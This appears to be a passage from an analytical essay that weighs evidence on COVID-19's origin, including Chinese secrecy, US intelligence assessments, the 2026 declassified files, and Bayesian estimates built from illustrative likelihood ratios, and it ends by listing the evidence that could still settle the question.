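
Chinese scientists collected samples at Wuhan's Huanan market in January 2020, but did not release the genetic data that showed raccoon dogs had been there until 2023. Whatever their reasons for the delay, some of the evidence China was slow to release favoured spillover.

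China had also been secretive about an earlier natural outbreak. SARS began spreading in Guangdong in November 2002, and officials played it down for months. In April 2003 a military surgeon, Jiang Yanyong, revealed that Beijing's hospitals had far more patients than the government admitted, and the government soon dismissed its health minister and the city's mayor. A year later the SARS virus escaped from a laboratory in Beijing, and the authorities acknowledged the leak and disciplined officials. Two cases are too few to establish a rate, but they give no sign that China is more secretive after laboratory accidents than after natural outbreaks.

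If China would withhold the laboratory's records 95% of the time after an accident and 90% of the time after a spillover, the same rates at which the more secretive factory withheld its log, then its refusal to release them raises the probability of an accident from 50% to 51%.

The best reply is that the accusation has harmed China so much that an innocent institute would surely have produced any records that cleared it. This is the box of apples argument, and it has some force. But an innocent institute's records could reveal sloppy safety practices or military work, both of which US officials have alleged. China may also expect its critics to call any clean records forged, much as analysts dismissed Iraq's true statement about its aluminium tubes. An analyst who finds the reply persuasive might lower the 90% to 60%. The ratio would then be about 1.6, and the probability of an accident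 would rise to 61%, which is a real change but far less than a confession would justify.

Other governments besides China have also withheld evidence. The United States has not given WHO the data behind its assessments. Germany told WHO that its report was still being prepared, rather than refusing outright. German newspapers had reported in March 2025 that the country's foreign intelligence service put the chance of a laboratory origin at 80% to 95%. Few people conclude that the United States is hiding proof of its own guilt, because intelligence agencies routinely protect their sources. China should get the same allowance for routine secrecy, even though it controls far more of the evidence that matters.

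### What the US agencies concluded

Eight US intelligence agencies and the National Intelligence Council, which prepares joint assessments, have taken positions on the origin of COVID-19. SAGO summarises the first two rounds of these positions. The third comes from a January 2025 memo that the advocacy group U.S. Right to Know obtained through a lawsuit and described in *Newly released U.S. intelligence memo reveals plans for independent COVID origins study*.

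| Assessment | Favour spillover | Favour a laboratory accident | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Four agencies and the council, all with low confidence | One agency, with moderate confidence | Three agencies |
| 2023 | Four agencies and the council | The FBI (moderate confidence) and the Department of Energy (low) | The CIA and one other |
| January 2025 | Four agencies and the council | The FBI, the Department of Energy and the CIA (low confidence) | Presumably one |

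Counting how many agencies hold each position would be misleading, because the agencies read many of the same reports. The 2021 assessment attributed their disagreements mostly to differences in how they weighed intelligence and scientific publications, and to gaps in both. The FBI and the Department of Energy favour an accident for different reasons. This would strengthen the case for an accident if those reasons rest on separate evidence, but outsiders cannot tell whether they do.

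News reports in 2025 said that new intelligence was not the reason the CIA changed its position. If so, the change tells outsiders how the agency now reads the evidence but adds no new evidence. U.S. Right to Know also found a line in the memo saying that two agencies had changed their confidence in some judgements "because of new reporting", but the names of those agencies and the nature of the reporting are blacked out. The memo says that both hypotheses remain plausible and that the agencies planned to set up a panel of outside experts.

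The confidence levels have not helped much. An official who briefed a congressional committee in September 2021 wrote afterwards that nobody there seemed to understand what "low confidence" meant, even after several explanations.

### The files released in June 2026

On 18 June 2026 Tulsi Gabbard, the outgoing director of national intelligence, declassified a collection of documents. She said that Fauci had funded research in Wuhan that "sparked COVID", and accused him of manipulating the agencies' assessments to hide it.

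*Tulsi Gabbard's Fauci Files Don't Prove What She Says They Prove* (DiResta, 2026) argues that the announcement claimed much more than the documents support. US money did support coronavirus research involving the Wuhan institute, but that was public knowledge. None of the documents identifies a US-funded virus that became the pandemic virus, and none is an intelligence assessment concluding that such research caused the pandemic. DiResta's criticism is convincing, but the origin is as uncertain as before, because a laboratory accident could have happened even if these files contain no proof of it.

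Some of the files count against the accusation. ODNI's *Possible reviewers for COVID Origins assessment* (2026) shows that in July 2021, when officials were looking for outside experts to review their assessment, one official ruled out Fauci because many people would think he had "a conflict of interest". The same file includes a March 2020 email from an analyst who thought the institute might have created the virus but advised colleagues to "pin it down hard" before saying so. The analyst also thought that China probably did carry out such research.

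Gabbard's office chose which documents to release, and readers don't know how many it chose from. The documents that support her claim are therefore weaker evidence than they seem, because the office may have picked the most favorable ones. The documents that undermine her claim are more informative, since she had no obvious reason to include them. Burgasov made a similar mistake when he supplied the papers on dead livestock around Sverdlovsk, which undermined his own account.

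ODNI's *Document Index* (2026) lists 67 items, but that number is not a good measure of the collection's value, because the agenda of one meeting appears twice and several other items are scientific papers that were already public.

On 23 November, Kamb (2026) reported in *Former CIA officer challenges secrecy over COVID origins records* that a retired CIA officer who helped review the intelligence on COVID-19's origins disputes the US government's position that it cannot release more. The officer says the reports were still readable after officials had removed the sensitive parts. If that is right, some of this evidence has been withheld rather than destroyed, and the government could release it.

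### Why calculations reach opposite answers

Several people have tried to combine this evidence using Bayes' rule. Rootclaim, a company that publishes probability estimates on disputed questions, put the chance of a laboratory origin at around 90%. In 2024 its founder, Saar Wilf, defended that conclusion in a debate with Peter Miller, an independent researcher, for a stake of $100,000. Both judges decided in favour of spillover.

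Much of the debate concerned the patients around the Huanan market. Miller thought it would be an extraordinary coincidence for a virus from a laboratory to appear first at one of the few places in the city that sold susceptible wild animals. Wilf replied that a crowded market is where people would first notice an outbreak, wherever it had begun. The disagreement is partly about missing evidence, because Wilf's explanation requires earlier infections elsewhere that nobody recorded.

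Some early cases probably went unrecorded. Doctors at first looked for severe pneumonia, and a link to the Huanan market made it easier for a patient to meet the official definition of a case. Of the 174 patients known to have fallen ill in 2019, about a third of those with enough information had a link to the Huanan market and 45% had no link to any market. Patients without a link to the Huanan market also tended to live near it. That suggests the virus was spreading outwards from there, but doctors may have searched hardest in that neighbourhood. The physicist Michael Weissman, whose own calculation favours a laboratory origin, argued in 2024 that the pattern of addresses shows this bias. The biologists Florence Débarre and Michael Worobey published a reply defending the market's central place among the early cases.

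Blood tests limit how many early infections there could have been. Chinese scientists tested blood that 32,484 Wuhan donors had given before the outbreak and reported no antibodies to the virus. Suppose the test was perfect and the donors were typical of the city's 11 million people. If 1,100 residents had already been infected, the chance of finding none among the donors would be about 4%. If 220 had, it would be 52%. The tests are therefore good evidence against a large hidden outbreak but weak evidence against a small one, which is all Wilf's explanation requires.

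The table uses invented figures to show how two analysts could reach opposite answers from the same evidence. Each figure is a likelihood ratio of spillover to laboratory accident, so figures below 1 favour an accident.

| Evidence | First analyst | Second analyst |
|---|---|---|
| The early patients clustered around the market | 20 | 2 |
| Nobody has found an infected animal | 0.88 | 0.2 |
| The institute had published no close ancestor of the virus | 2.5 | 1.25 |
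| China has withheld evidence | 0.94 | 0.5 |
| Probability of spillover, starting from even odds | 98% | 20% |

The two analysts' figures for the market patients differ by a factor of 10, and their figures for the three rows on missing evidence together differ by a factor of about 17. If the second analyst accepted the first's figures for the missing evidence but remained sceptical about the market, the second analyst's answer would rise from 20% to 81%. The missing animal matters most, because 0.2 is appropriate only if somebody searched thoroughly and would have reported a positive result. SAGO's findings about the animals and the farms are strong evidence against that.

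The top row is harder to settle, and so are the prior odds, which depend on how often each kind of event starts an outbreak. Multiplying the rows is also valid only if they are independent, and they may not be, because a government that hides evidence makes it less likely that anyone will find an infected animal. An analyst who gives spillover one low figure for the missing animal and another for the secrecy may be counting the secrecy twice.

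Given these considerations, spillover seems the more probable hypothesis, and SAGO was right to call it the better supported. But a reasonable analyst could put its probability well below 95%, so the question is still undetermined.

### What could still settle it

| Missing evidence | What it could show | Can it still turn up? |
|---|---|---|
| The live animals on sale in December 2019 | Whether any were infected | Almost certainly not, unless someone kept samples |
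| Animal samples stored before 2020 | A nearly identical virus in a farmed or wild animal | Yes, if a laboratory still has them |
| The market's supply records | Which farms and traders to investigate | In part, though some illegal sales may never have been recorded |
| The institute's inventories and notebooks | Whether it had a nearly identical virus | Yes, unless someone has destroyed or altered them |
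| Health records and stored blood from its staff | Whether anyone caught the virus before the outbreak | Yes, if the institute kept them |
| The 508 patient sequences | How the virus spread in early 2020 | Yes |

The stored animal samples and the institute's records could best distinguish between the two hypotheses. A nearly identical virus in a farm animal's sample from autumn 2019 would come close to confirming spillover. The same virus in the institute's freezer would greatly strengthen the case for an accident but not quite prove it, because researchers collect viruses from the same animals that could infect a trader. Antibodies in a researcher's blood from November 2019 would help bring that case closer to proof.

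Investigators would have to test old samples carefully. Italian researchers reported antibodies to the virus in 111 of 959 blood samples, the earliest from September 2019, which would put the virus in Italy months before anyone noticed it in Wuhan. A laboratory in Rotterdam could not confirm the result. SAGO points out that false positives alone could account for all the positive results, and that the researchers had not tested blood from earlier years for comparison.

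Negative results would be harder to interpret. If China published an inventory tomorrow that did not include the virus, the odds would barely change, because China has had nearly seven years to edit the list. Outside inspectors would learn much more if they could choose which freezers to open, compare the notebooks with suppliers' invoices and question staff in private, but they could not rule out an infection during fieldwork.

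Testing animals now is unlikely to reveal the source, though SAGO recommends it to prevent the next pandemic. SAGO also thinks tracing the market's animals back to their farms would still be worthwhile. The farms' records and any stored blood from people who worked there may not last indefinitely, even if nobody tries to get rid of them.
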